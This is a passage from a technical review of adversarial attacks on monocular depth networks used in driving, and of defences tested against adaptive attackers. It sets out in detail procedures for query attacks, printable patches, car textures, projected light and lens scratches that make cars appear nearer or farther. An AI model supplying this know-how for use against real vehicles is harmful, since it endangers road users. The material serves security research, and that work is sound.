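minimise L(f_1(x + δ), t_1) + L(f_2(x + δ), t_2), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here f_1 and f_2 are the two networks, and t_1 and t_2 are their target depth maps. At every budget, the resulting perturbation worked on each network as well as one computed for that network alone.

Wong and colleagues took this as a sign that the two networks share a vulnerable space, and suggested that optimising over many networks might lead to perturbations that transfer to any of them. The result doesn't require any shared weakness, however. In the toy model used earlier, the predicted depth was a weighted sum of 368,640 pixel values, and the largest possible shift was 18.4 metres. Two such networks with completely unrelated weights would still have matching signs for about half of the values. Changing only those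 values by 5 levels moves both predictions by

184,320 × 0.00001 × 5 ≈ 9.2 metres

The same perturbation typically changes the predicted depth by about 0.02 metres on a third network, again with unrelated weights. An image has so many pixel values that one perturbation can work on two networks and still have almost no effect on another.

The joint attack used the gradients of both networks, so it is a white-box attack on both, and its success on them is not transfer. A test of transfer has to leave one network out of the optimisation, for example by computing the perturbation on Monodepth and Monodepth2 and then trying it on PackNet. The only perturbations Wong and colleagues tried on PackNet were computed on single networks. Using several source networks may well help perturbations transfer between depth networks too, since networks trained on the same streets have something in common and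 researchers had already proposed the method for attacks on classifiers.

### Attacks that only query the network

A query attack needs no source network, but it does need the full depth map for each altered image, which some online services return but a car normally would not. It also takes many queries, because each one shows only whether a single attempted change helped, while one gradient shows how each of Monodepth2's 368,640 input values affects the loss.

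In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, Daimo, Ono and Suzuki made the search smaller by changing only the surface of one object. They divided it into blocks and gave each block one of ten patterns of 8 × 8 pixels, or no pattern. The search then went as follows:

1. Create 100 random candidates, each with its own patterns and its own assignment of patterns to blocks.
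2. Query the network with each candidate and record two scores, the distance between the object's predicted depth and the target, and the size of the perturbation.
3. Make new candidates by adding to one candidate a multiple of the difference between two others, and then making small random changes.
4. Keep a new candidate where it improves on an old one, and repeat for up to 5,000 generations.

The two scores conflict, so the search keeps a range of perturbations, from strong to faint, instead of enforcing a fixed perturbation budget. If each generation tests 100 candidates, a full run takes 500,000 queries.

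On Monodepth2, the attack worked in two of three street scenes. In one, the top and middle of a car disappeared from the depth map, and in another, only the front bumper remained. The third car barely changed. In computer-generated rooms, a wardrobe and a refrigerator vanished, but a dining table with chairs did not, perhaps because the attack could change only the table top. The evidence is mostly pictures of a few scenes, but it shows that an attacker can manipulate depth estimates without gradients or a source network. In a later study on designing patterns of projected light, Daimo and Ono reduced the total computation by mixing evaluations that need little computation with ones that need more.

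*Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested a much shorter search, which had little effect. It ran the Square attack, which tries random changes in square areas and keeps those that raise the error, on Monodepth2. The attack could alter only a vehicle pasted into the scene, changing pixel values by up to 0.1 on a 0 to 1 scale, or about 26 on a 0 to 255 scale. After 5,000 queries, the vehicle's predicted depth had changed by 0.92 metres on average, compared with 10.2 metres for a white-box attack with the same limit and 0.32 metres for blurring the image without an attack.

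Cheng, Han and colleagues concluded that black-box attacks perform poorly on depth, but they used only 5,000 queries, which is low for this kind of search. Cheng, Liu and colleagues used far more in BadPart, which designs a visible patch instead of a faint perturbation. It repeatedly picks a small square within the patch, favouring places where the error is already large, and tries 20 random noise patterns there. It then estimates the gradient by averaging the patterns, with more weight on those that raised the error and negative weight on those that lowered it.

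The table shows how much farther away Monodepth2 estimated the patched area to be with an adversarial patch than with a plain black one. Each patch covered 2 per cent of the image. The last column is for a universal patch, tested on new scenes.

| Queries | Patch for one image | Universal patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 m | 1.9 m |
| 5,000 | 6.1 m | 2.0 m |
| 10,000 | 9.1 m | 2.4 m |
| 30,000 | 24.2 m | 12.3 m |
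| 50,000 | 51.0 m | 19.4 m |

A tester who stopped the universal search at 10,000 queries would have judged Monodepth2 fairly safe. With up to a million queries, the universal patch reached 89.8 metres, almost the same as the 91.0 metres of a white-box patch. With the same limit on PlaneDepth, a 2023 network, the universal patch reached only 46.9 metres, compared with 90.2 metres for a white-box patch.

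BadPart also worked on a Google portrait depth estimation service whose weights the attackers did not have. After 50,000 queries, which took less than four hours, the patch lowered the estimated depth of the area it covered by 43.5 per cent.

These numbers don't apply to perturbations that people can't see. BadPart can set the pixels in its patch to any colour, and its error is measured only over the patched area. The query-based projector attack by Kusakabe and colleagues was also visible. It is unclear how much damage a perturbation with a budget of 5 or 8 could do after a million queries.

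### Models that share an encoder

Early transfer tests used networks that research groups had trained separately. Since 2023, many developers have started from the same few public encoders, especially DINOv2, so an attacker may have a copy of most of the target network without having access to the target itself.

If the developer leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only a depth head, an encoder attack like those of Silva and colleagues should transfer well, because the attack doesn't use the head.

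Fine-tuning the encoder makes it much harder to predict whether a perturbation will still work. In the classification tests by Pulfer and colleagues, the attack mostly failed once fine-tuning had adjusted the whole network. In depth estimation, Cheng, Han and colleagues computed perturbations on three fine-tuned copies of Monodepth2 and applied them to the original. These caused errors of 0.5, 1.1 and 2.7 metres, compared with 6.1 metres for an attack computed on the original. They had trained the copies to resist attacks, though, so ordinary fine-tuning may preserve more of the effect.

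Transfer between different public encoders may be weaker still. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) covers attacks on detectors of AI-generated images built on the encoders DINOv2, CLIP and Swin. Perturbations computed on CLIP or Swin fooled the DINOv2 detectors only 8 to 10 per cent of the time. Perturbations computed on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detectors 31 per cent of the time and the Swin detectors 28 per cent. A detector only has to choose between two labels, so these rates are little help in predicting depth errors in metres.

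As of December 2026, no published work seems to have tested whether small pixel changes transfer between depth models that share an encoder. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between depth networks, but for scratches on a camera lens.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) describes a suitable starting point, with simple heads for depth and other tasks trained on DINO and DINOv2. A tester could compute perturbations on DINOv2 with one depth head, then apply them to three models: the same encoder with a different depth head, Depth Anything V2 (whose encoder started as DINOv2), and a depth network with an unrelated encoder. Large errors on the first two but not the third would mean that the attack transfers through the shared encoder. A large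 error on only the first would mean that fine-tuning already offers some protection. For Depth Anything V2, the tester should keep the scale and shift fitted on the clean prediction.

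## Why edited pixels do not carry over to real scenes

Even if a perturbation works on an unseen network, an attacker who can only change the scene has to get it through the camera's lens, sensor and processing before it reaches the network's input. Most of the perturbations described so far would probably not survive this.

### What happens between the scene and the network

Most digital perturbations cover the whole frame, which Yamanaka and colleagues gave as the reason such perturbations don't suit the real world. An attacker can paint a wall or a car but not the sky. Being unable to alter the sky might not matter much, because Wong and colleagues found that the perturbations that rescale a scene's predicted depth were concentrated on the road and along the edges of objects. But edges are also hard to paint, since the outline of a car changes as the camera moves.

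Sensor noise alone is unlikely to stop an attack. A perturbation of 5 brightness levels may be no larger than the noise of a camera in poor light, but noise has random signs, so its effects on the predicted depth mostly cancel, as in the toy model used earlier. Adding such noise to the perturbation would leave the attack almost intact, although real networks are less linear than this model.

Rounding also does less harm in a real scene than in a saved file, because light does not arrive in whole brightness levels. If a pattern brightens a surface by half a level, about half of the pixels cross to the next level, so the average change is still half a level.

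JPEG compression can erase most of a small perturbation. It splits a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block by the strengths of 64 wave patterns, and rounds each strength to a multiple of a fixed step. A perturbation that raises or lowers each pixel by 5 levels in a random-looking way typically changes each strength by about 5. In the example table of the JPEG standard, the steps for brightness range from 10 to 121, so on a smooth stretch of road most of the perturbation rounds to zero. An attacker could instead arrange the same 5-level changes in stripes two pixels wide, lined up with the blocks. This adds 40 to a single strength whose step is about 20, so the change survives rounding, but the attacker has far fewer patterns to choose from. Compression is not an obstacle if the network receives uncompressed frames.

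Printing, projection and lighting change the perturbation's colours. A printer cannot reproduce every colour, and a projector can only brighten a surface, so it cannot reproduce the parts of the perturbation that darken pixels. Shade also reduces the pattern's contrast, so a difference of 5 levels in full light becomes roughly 2.5 when the light halves, unless the camera's exposure compensates.

Keeping the perturbation aligned with the camera's pixels is probably the hardest obstacle. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels records 20 frames per second on a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour. The back of a parked car, 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres away, is 63 pixels wide in the image. One frame later the camera is 0.7 metres closer and the same surface is 65 pixels wide, so a pattern on its edges has moved by about a pixel. Neighbouring values in a perturbation often have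 opposite signs, so this shift puts many of them in the wrong place. Resizing adds to the problem because a pattern in the scene has to be coarse enough to remain visible after pixels are averaged. Wong and colleagues shrank KITTI frames from about 1242 × 375 pixels to 640 × 192 before attacking them, so each pixel they edited corresponded to almost four camera pixels.

### Computing the perturbation in time

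A per-image perturbation also cannot be computed until the image has been captured. Wong and colleagues needed about 12 seconds per frame on a GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card, while Monodepth2 makes a prediction in 22 milliseconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 167 metres in 12 seconds, so the perturbation would be ready only after the car had left the scene it was computed for.

Those 12 seconds cover 500 steps, however. A single step takes about 24 milliseconds, which fits into the 50 milliseconds between frames at 20 frames per second. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, one step more than doubled the depth error, but on most networks it moved chosen objects by only a few metres. So even on 2020 hardware, the time limit was a much greater obstacle to shifting objects precisely than to making the depth estimates less accurate.

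A universal perturbation is computed in advance, which removes the time limit, but the other obstacles remain. The pattern still covers the sky, which an attacker cannot paint, and its faint colours have to survive printing and compression. It also has to stay aligned with the pixels of the frame, whereas a pattern painted on a wall or road shifts in the camera's view as the car moves.

### Two opposite views of the danger

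In 2020, two groups ran similar, entirely digital experiments and drew opposite conclusions. Wong and colleagues wrote that "we are safe for now" and that their perturbations could not cause harm outside academic research, because they took too long to compute and did not transfer. Zhang and colleagues called attacks on depth estimation a real threat and warned that a pedestrian 8 metres away could appear to be 68 metres away.

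The two groups disagree more about the attacker than about the results. Wong and colleagues treat an attacker without access to the network as the practical case, and they want the attack to produce a chosen scene in each frame. Zhang and colleagues get their strongest results by assuming an attacker who has the network's weights and can write to its input. They also count any large error as a success, and they include universal perturbations, which need no computing on the road.

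Neither group discusses how the attacker would reach the pixels. Later work treats gaining that access as a separate and more demanding kind of attack. He and colleagues rule out the likely points of entry: the camera's electronics or firmware, the victim's software, and the path that carries image data while the system runs. Kusakabe and colleagues argue that physical attacks are more realistic because they don't require compromising the target system.

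An attacker who controls the image stream avoids almost all of these obstacles. The perturbation does not have to be printable or lined up with a moving object, and the only remaining obstacle is computing time. But such an attacker may not need an adversarial perturbation, because they could replay old video or, with deeper access to the system, change the depth map directly. The advantage of a faint perturbation is that recorded frames look normal to an investigator, and other networks that use the same frames may still work.

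In *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) used the programming interface of CARLA, a driving simulator, to alter a car's camera image and depth map before the planning software received them. The planning software calculated that a stopped fire truck was far away, so the car braked too late and hit it. Because the researchers edited the simulator's own depth map and did not run a depth network, the crash shows what a wrong depth map can do to a planner, but not how easily an attack can produce one.

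Wong and colleagues' reassurance was probably right about their own perturbations when the attacker is outside the car. It was too broad for attacks on depth estimation in general, because Yamanaka and colleagues published a printed attack in the same year.

### Printing a faint perturbation

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested how much of a faint perturbation survives printing. They wanted to challenge the belief that a camera's distortions are themselves a good defence. As evidence of that belief, they cite the security conference Black Hat, which had been reluctant to accept talks on attacks against vision systems because most companies didn't feel affected.

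The researchers attacked ResNet-50, an image classifier, so the experiment did not involve depth. They altered six photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, using 12 steps of PGD. They then printed the results on an office laser printer, photographed the prints with a hand-held iPhone, and used printed markers to straighten and crop each picture automatically.

They then put the printer and camera inside the attack:

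1. Print the current image, photograph it and crop the photograph.
2. Run the classifier on the photograph and compute the gradient with respect to its pixels.
3. Change the digital file according to the signs of that gradient, as if the file and the photograph were the same image.
4. Clip the changes to the budget, and repeat.

Step 3 is necessary because there is no formula for the gradient through a printer and a camera. The shortcut, called a straight-through estimator, relies on the fact that brightening a pixel in the file also brightens the matching pixel in the photograph. The size of the gradient may be wrong, but PGD uses only its sign. If the crop is off by a pixel, even the signs can be wrong, and Xu and colleagues report that some of their crops were imperfect.

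The table shows how many of the six images the classifier still recognised. The classifier recognised five of the six originals, both as files and as photographs of the printed page.

| Budget | Ordinary attack, as a file | Ordinary attack, printed | Attack tuned through the camera, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Printing removed roughly half of the ordinary attack's effect. Raising the budget from 2 to 16 hardly helped, whereas tuning the perturbations through the real camera fooled the classifier on every image at a budget of only 4. So the ordinary perturbations weakened mainly because they were wrong for that printer and camera, and less because they were faint. The tuned images were also specialised for that setup, since the classifier still got three right when given the unprinted files at a budget of 4.

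The test used only six images. Xu and colleagues made 113 printouts and took 113 photographs, so they apparently photographed each printout once, which made the test easier than a real scene. The results don't show whether a tuned print would still work in a second photograph, from another angle or in other light.

A second experiment tested object detection in CARLA. Xu and colleagues changed a rectangular picture within each of 20 street scenes, using the simulator's renderer in place of a real camera. The detector's average precision, a score for finding vehicles and pedestrians, was 43.3 per cent with the unaltered picture. Changes tuned using the renderer lowered it to 17.1 per cent at a budget of 4 and 4.2 per cent at a budget of 8. A picture made without using the renderer, but with no limit on its colours, lowered it only to 38.7 per cent. As in the printing test, knowing the camera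 mattered more than having a large budget.

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment for depth. An attack on a classifier has to change only one label, while an attack on depth has to change predictions at many pixels, and steering those predictions towards chosen values is harder still. The classification result makes a faint physical attack on depth more plausible, at least for a flat picture in front of a fixed camera, but it gives no estimate of the depth error in metres.

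### A visible patch for depth

To attack depth estimation, Yamanaka and colleagues designed a visible square patch with no limit on its colours, which an attacker can print and place in a scene. The patch only has to control the predicted depth of the area it covers, but it must do so in many scenes. They trained it on the 22,600 KITTI images in the Eigen training set.

To prepare the patch for a real camera, they randomly transformed it before pasting it into each training image. They changed its brightness, contrast and size, rotated it by up to 20 degrees, moved its corners to imitate a slanted view, and added noise of up to 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that noise reaches about 26 levels, more than the limit of 16 that Zhang and colleagues set. A pattern that still works after these changes cannot depend on exact pixel values or alignment.

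The loss has three parts:

L = L_depth + α · L_print + β · L_smooth

- L_depth is the sum of |t − f_i| over the pixels the patch covers, where f_i is the predicted depth at pixel i and t is the depth the attacker wants, either 3 or 150 metres.
- L_print adds up, for every pixel of the patch, the distance between its colour and the nearest colour in a set of printable ones.
- L_smooth is the sum of √((p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})²), where p_{i,j} is the value in row i and column j of the patch.

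The weights α and β are set by experiment. The last term penalises fine texture, which a camera would blur or distort. A surface of one colour scores zero, and a checkerboard of single pixels with values 0 and 1 gets the highest possible score, about 1.4 per pixel.

Yamanaka and colleagues attacked two convolutional networks with patches. The 2018 network has a VGG-16 encoder and learned to imitate a stereo network. The 2019 network has a larger DenseNet-161 encoder and learned from measured depth. The patches worked well on the 2018 network, both when pasted into images and when printed. A printed patch also kept its effect when turned 15 degrees in either direction.

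The effect was much weaker on the 2019 network. A printed patch meant to look 150 metres away did almost nothing near the bottom of the picture but came closer to its target depth near the top. Yamanaka and colleagues explain that this network links depth closely to vertical position, so an object at the bottom of the picture is hard to make look far away. This fits the cue experiments of van Dijk and de Croon. Yamanaka's team also suggests that the network's greater complexity made it more robust, but this is harder to judge because the two networks differ in so many ways. The evidence is all example pictures, with no average error for either network.

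They also calculated which parts of the depth map a patch could affect. For each output pixel, they summed the gradients of its depth with respect to every value in the patch area and took the absolute value of the total. On the 2018 network, the region identified this way lay close around the patch and matched the damage they saw.

The map is a weak test of whether a billboard could make a car disappear, the question Wong and colleagues asked, even though it seems to show that one could not. Adding gradients before taking the absolute value lets positive and negative ones cancel, so the total measures how depth responds when every value in the area rises by the same amount. An attacker chooses the sign of each change separately, so a better measure is the sum of the absolute gradients, which can be large even where the map shows nothing.

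### Textures for whole cars

A flat patch works only from some angles. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) covers an entire car with an adversarial texture. Its method, 3D2Fool, tiles a square of 128 × 128 pixels, takes a random crop and renders it onto a 3D car. The training images show the car from all sides at distances of 3 to 15 metres, with simulated glare, shadow, rain and fog. The main loss is the mean square of 1/depth over the car, which is smallest when the car seems infinitely far away. Like Yamanaka and colleagues' method, 3D2Fool also penalises rough texture and unprintable colours.

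The table gives the average change in the car's predicted depth in CARLA. The last column is the share of the car where the prediction changed by at least 10 metres.

| Network | Random colours | Best earlier patch | 3D2Fool | Share changed by 10 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 3.1 m | 6.9 m | 12.8 m | 50% |
| Depth Hints | 2.8 m | 6.1 m | 10.3 m | 41% |
| ManyDepth | 1.1 m | 3.1 m | 6.8 m | 25% |
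| RobustDepth | 0.2 m | 1.0 m | 2.2 m | 3% |

Zheng and colleagues retrained the earlier patches and spread them over the whole car, which the patches weren't designed for, so the comparison probably favours 3D2Fool. The random colours are a useful control, and on Monodepth2 they caused about a quarter of the full effect.

RobustDepth, which was trained on images with simulated bad weather, was by far the hardest to fool. Its resistance may come from that training, but Zheng and colleagues do not report an attack designed to overcome it. In their physical tests, printed textures on model cars caused errors of more than 10 metres.

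### Light tuned on real equipment

In December 2025, Kusakabe and colleagues applied the idea of tuning an attack through the real camera to depth estimation. To attack Depth Anything V2 without a simulator, they projected each candidate pattern onto the object, photographed the scene, ran the depth network and kept the patterns that brought the prediction closest to the target.

Kusakabe and colleagues compared simulated and projected attacks on an older convolutional network. They first designed a pattern in simulation that made the right half of a locker vanish from the depth map. When they projected the same pattern onto the real locker, the effect was much weaker. Tuning the pattern on the real equipment produced an effect comparable to the simulated one. They attribute the gap to differences between simulation and reality, and mention that surface reflectance, ambient light and camera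 noise are hard to simulate.

The tuning took 800 rounds of 31 patterns, or 24,800 projections, onto a stationary scale model. An attacker on a street would have to keep the car, the projector and the daylight constant throughout, or prepare the pattern on a copy of the scene.

### Changing what the lens sees

A mark on the camera lens stays in the same place in every frame, so it resembles a universal perturbation. The attacker designs it once, and it affects whatever the camera sees, including the road and the sky. He et al. describe earlier attacks of this kind, in which a translucent printed sticker on the lens fooled image classifiers and object detectors.

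The resemblance is limited, because a camera focused on the road cannot also focus on its own lens. Using the formula from He and colleagues, a single point on the lens cover of their camera becomes a blur almost 2 millimetres wide on the sensor, or about 400 pixels if each pixel is 5 micrometres wide. A sticker can therefore add broad, smooth patches of colour but not the fine pattern of a digital universal perturbation.

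Zhou and colleagues put a second lens a few centimetres in front of the camera. The idea follows from the formula for apparent size: a concave lens shrinks an object's image, so the object should appear farther away, and a convex lens does the opposite. For a distant object and a concave lens, their equations reduce to roughly

new depth = old depth × (1 + (b − f_c) / F)

where b is the gap between the two lenses, f_c the camera's focal length and F the strength of the added lens, given as a positive focal length. With b = 12, f_c = 2.6 and F = 20 centimetres, a car at 9 metres should appear at about 13.2.

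But depth networks do not always rely on apparent size. In a digital test on Monodepth2, Zhou and colleagues enlarged or shrank either the whole picture or only a circle around a car. The third column below gives the distance expected from apparent size alone.

| Change | Depth before | Depth expected from size | Predicted depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture, cropped to 0.8 and enlarged | 21.1 m | 16.9 m | 16.4 m |
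| Whole picture, cropped to 0.6 and enlarged | 21.1 m | 12.6 m | 14.0 m |
| Circle enlarged 2 times | 24.7 m | 12.3 m | 17.3 m |
| Circle enlarged 3 times | 24.7 m | 8.2 m | 11.4 m |
| Circle shrunk to 0.6 | 14.0 m | 23.3 m | 14.8 m |

Enlarging the whole picture worked about as expected, while shrinking only a circle around the car did almost nothing. This makes sense if the network estimates distance mainly from where the car touches the road, as van Dijk and de Croon found for similar networks. Both edits change the car's size, but enlarging the whole picture moves that point much more.

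With real concave lenses, predicted depth differed from expected depth by 11.5 per cent on average, which Zhou and colleagues present as evidence that the attack works. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of their settings should change depth only slightly. If the lens had done nothing and the network had been perfectly accurate, the average difference would have been about 13 per cent.

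Individual measurements vary. With the 20-centimetre lens at a gap of 12 centimetres, the estimated distance to a car 12 metres away rose from 12.7 to 16.7 metres on a phone camera, close to the expected 17.6. On a test vehicle's camera, it rose only from 11.7 to 12.3 metres. At 6 metres, the same lens made the car appear closer on the vehicle's camera, when it should have appeared farther away.

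The added lens also blurs part of the picture, and Zhou and colleagues suggest using this blur to detect the attack. Three existing blur detectors found the affected area in one example image. To judge this method, a tester would also need to know how often rain, dirt or ordinary defocus causes false alarms. Zhou and colleagues consider other sensors, such as laser scanners, one of the most effective defences, provided that the system does not give much weight to the camera's depth estimates.

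### Scratches that act only in bright light

A June 2026 paper by He and colleagues describes a less conspicuous way to tamper with a camera. The attacker scratches the lens or its protective cover while the vehicle is unattended. The scratch usually has no visible effect, but when headlights or a strong reflection shine on it, it scatters the light into a long streak across the image. The streak changes the predicted depth of the car behind it. Unlike a sticker, the scratch does not alter every frame, and the streak moves with the light.

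The attacker can choose only the angle and position of each scratch, so two scratches give four numbers to optimise, compared with hundreds of thousands of values in a digital perturbation. He and colleagues searched for the best combination without gradients, using 100 evaluations per sequence of driving images.

In digital tests on nuScenes, a dataset of driving scenes, the strongest scratches made a target car appear 32 per cent closer on one depth network and 36 per cent farther on another. Random scratches had less effect in every condition. For Monodepth2 at night, they shifted depth by 8 per cent on average, against 29 per cent for the optimised ones. The optimised scratches kept between 24 and 92 per cent of their effect on cars and scenes that the attacker had not seen, depending on the network and the conditions, as long as the car appeared at a similar distance and angle.

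For the physical test, He and colleagues mounted two cameras about 3 centimetres apart, one behind a scratched cover and the other behind a clean one, and drove a car towards them. They had no laser measurements, so they used the clean camera's prediction as the reference. The effect was strongest between 15 and 30 metres. In one daytime recording, the predicted distance to the car was about 20 metres through the clean cover and about 26 metres through the scratched one.

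In control tests with clean covers on both cameras, the two predictions differed by at most about 1.5 per cent by day and, for the depth network, by 3.3 per cent at night, so the difference between the cameras is too small to explain the result. With the scratched cover in place but the car's headlights off, the average difference was 0.1 per cent, so the scratch needs the light to work.

A second camera did not prevent the attack either. When He and colleagues scratched the cover of one camera in a commercial stereo pair, the system reported a surface about 2 metres away where the real one was 21 metres away.

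Several countermeasures were tried on the same depth network. For each one, the table shows how much farther away the target appeared at night than in the prediction for a clean image given the same treatment.

| Countermeasure | Remaining shift |
|---|---|
| None | 23.0% |
| Flare removal (Flare7K++) | 21.5% |
| Flare removal (MFDNet) | 19.6% |
| Low-light enhancement (Zero-DCE) | 22.6% |
| Low-light enhancement (Retinexformer) | 15.9% |
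| Denoising (NAFNet) | 22.2% |
| Contrast enhancement (CLAHE) | 16.9% |
| Training on scratched images, attack re-optimised | 20.2% |

Flare removal worked better by day, when it left only 30 to 45 per cent of the shift. But it raised the processing time per frame from about 15 milliseconds to 50 with MFDNet and 170 with Flare7K++. MFDNet also erased real headlights. Contrast enhancement reduced the shift in the table but strengthened the opposite attack, which makes the predicted depth closer, from 32.4 to 37.8 per cent. Retinexformer changed the predicted depth by 7.8 per cent even on clean images.

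He and colleagues describe optimising the scratches again with the countermeasure in place only for the last row, so the other rows may overstate the protection against an attacker who knows which filter the car uses. Training on scratched images barely helped once the attacker adapted, and at night it raised the network's error on clean images from 13.9 to 19.8 per cent. He and colleagues conclude that an effective defence probably has to inspect the lens itself, but they did not test such a defence.

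## Testing defences

A defence against digital attacks can alter the image before the network receives it, train the network to resist perturbations, or check the output for signs of an attack. Any of these can look effective against an attacker who doesn't know about it. A tester therefore needs to use an adaptive attack, which is computed with full knowledge of the defence, and to measure how much the defence reduces accuracy on clean images.

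### Altering the image

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, so neighbouring changes with opposite signs cancel. It weakens fine patterns much more than coarse ones. If the blur covers 9 × 9 pixels with a standard deviation of 3, stripes one pixel wide keep about 5 per cent of their strength, while a smooth wave that repeats every 20 pixels keeps about 78 per cent.

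In 2020, Wong and colleagues added perturbations they had already computed to images, then blurred the images. At the largest perturbation limit, about 5 on the 0 to 255 scale, attacks meant to rescale the scene by 10 per cent still brought Monodepth2's depth predictions to within about 3 per cent of the target. An attack with no effect would have left the predictions 9 to 11 per cent away, so the blurred attacks closed about 70 per cent of the gap. Unblurred attacks did equally well at a tenth of the limit, so an attacker could offset the blur by raising the limit tenfold.

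This attack was not adaptive, although a blur is easy to include in the gradient calculation. Wong and colleagues also give no error for blurred clean images. Blurring alone changes the prediction, so part of the remaining 3 per cent may be damage from the blur rather than protection.

Diffusion denoising adds random noise to the image to mask the perturbation, then uses a pretrained diffusion model to remove the noise in one step. In 2025, Belousov and colleagues tested this on depth networks built on DINOv2, using NYU Depth V2 and a budget of 3. With little noise, the smallest network's RMSE on clean images rose only from 0.55 to 0.58 metres. With a lot of noise, it rose to 0.79 metres, and the largest network's rose by 57 per cent, from 0.42 to 0.66 metres.

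They then made the attack adaptive by running the denoiser inside it. Against low-noise denoising, this raised the error under PGD from 1.4 metres to 6.1, almost as high as with no defence. Against high-noise denoising, the error rose only from 0.8 metres to 1.1. The perturbations that worked best against high-noise denoising had almost no effect on the unprotected network, so a tester who first screened perturbations on that network would have discarded them.

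In 2026, Belousov and colleagues tried Floyd–Steinberg dithering, a technique from printing. It rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels. With three levels (0, 127.5 and 255), a value of 100 becomes 127.5, and the algorithm darkens the pixels that follow by 27.5 in total to compensate. A faint change may vanish in the rounding, or it may flip a pixel to another level and alter the rounding of the pixels after it. Dithering roughly preserves the average brightness of each area, so a coarse perturbation can partly survive it, as it can survive blur.

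The table gives the smallest network's RMSE in metres. SIA is the attack that averages gradients over transformed copies of the image. The last column gives the worst result from attacks that took some account of the defence.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | SIA | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 6.41 | 4.11 | Not applicable |
| Blur | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Low-noise diffusion | 0.58 | 1.42 | 3.66 | 6.1 |
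| High-noise diffusion | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 1.1 |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Dithering, 5 levels | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.72 | 1.96 |

Dithering to three levels seems to offer the best trade-off, with little clean error and less than a metre of error under every attack. But the informed attacks in the blur and dithering rows were weaker than those on diffusion. The rounding in dithering has no useful gradient, so Belousov and colleagues used the same straight-through shortcut Xu and colleagues used for a printer and camera. As they describe it, the attack models the dithering but not the blur that follows. In the row for blur alone, the attack therefore modelled dithering, which that defence doesn't use, and left out the blur.

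*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* averages features instead of pixels. The method shifts the image by every combination of up to d whole pixels horizontally and vertically, in either direction. It runs the encoder on each copy, realigns the features and averages them. With d = 3, this takes 49 encoder passes. If the perturbation's effects on the copies were unrelated to one another, averaging would reduce its typical effect on the features to 1/√49, or a seventh.

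The gains in depth estimation were much smaller. Under a 10-step attack with a budget of 8, averaging lowered the RMSE of the base DINOv2 network from 0.645 to 0.564 metres, which recovered about a third of the damage. For the large network it recovered only 7 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 68 per cent is for the base network's squared relative error, which gives most weight to large errors on nearby surfaces. The main results omit the depth error for clean images with the defence switched on. In classification, the defence lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 85.0 to 84.9 per cent.

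The adaptive test was also on classification, using a network already trained to resist attacks. Averaging raised its accuracy under a 100-step attack from 46.4 to 55.2 per cent, but accuracy fell to 52.4 per cent when the attacker computed gradients through all the shifted copies. *Test-Time Defense* describes the memory this attack needs, 10.6 gigabytes per image instead of 0.35, as an extra protection. The protection is weak, because many single graphics cards have enough memory and an attacker could reduce the requirement by using only a few random shifts at each step.

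Hu and Okatani's 2019 saliency mask is also applied before the depth network. It raised the error on clean images by 23 per cent, and a one-step adaptive attack undid most of its protection.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training exposes the network to perturbed images and adjusts its weights until the perturbations matter less. Wong and colleagues computed rescaling perturbations for 22,600 KITTI pairs and trained Monodepth2 to reduce

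|f(x) − f(x + δ)| / f(x)

At the largest budget, attacks meant to make the retrained network predict depths 10 per cent closer or farther got about halfway, ending about 5 per cent from the target. Before retraining, they closed more than 94 per cent of the gap. Retraining protected the network better than blurring did at the same budget.

The loss does not require measured depth. But if both predictions come from the network being trained, the network can reach zero loss by outputting the same depth map for every image. The error on clean images would show whether training pushes the network towards this, but Wong and colleagues do not report that error.

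Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation Against Physical-World Attacks*, avoided this loophole by using a second view of the scene:

1. Paste a photograph of a car into a street picture, at a random distance of 5 to 10 metres and an angle of up to 30 degrees. Paste it into a picture from a neighbouring viewpoint too, where the geometry says it should appear.
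2. Perturb the car in the first picture only, so that the network overestimates its distance.
3. Use the depth predicted from the perturbed picture to rebuild the clean first picture out of the second.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference between the rebuilt picture and the clean one.

With cameras 0.54 metres apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, a car at 7 metres shifts by 54 pixels between the views. If the attack doubles the car's predicted distance, step 3 applies a shift of only 27 pixels and copies the wrong pixels. A constant depth map would cause the same error.

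They fine-tuned Monodepth2 with two kinds of training attack. One could change up to a tenth of the car's pixels by any amount, and the other could change all the car's pixels by up to a tenth of the brightness range, about 26 levels. They also compared rebuilding with two simpler training methods. One used the original network's predictions on clean pictures as labels. The other, contrastive training, made the encoder's features for clean and attacked pictures more alike.

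The table gives the clean RMSE on KITTI and the average change in predicted depth under attack, both in metres. Budgets are on the 0 to 255 scale. Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, had a budget of 26.

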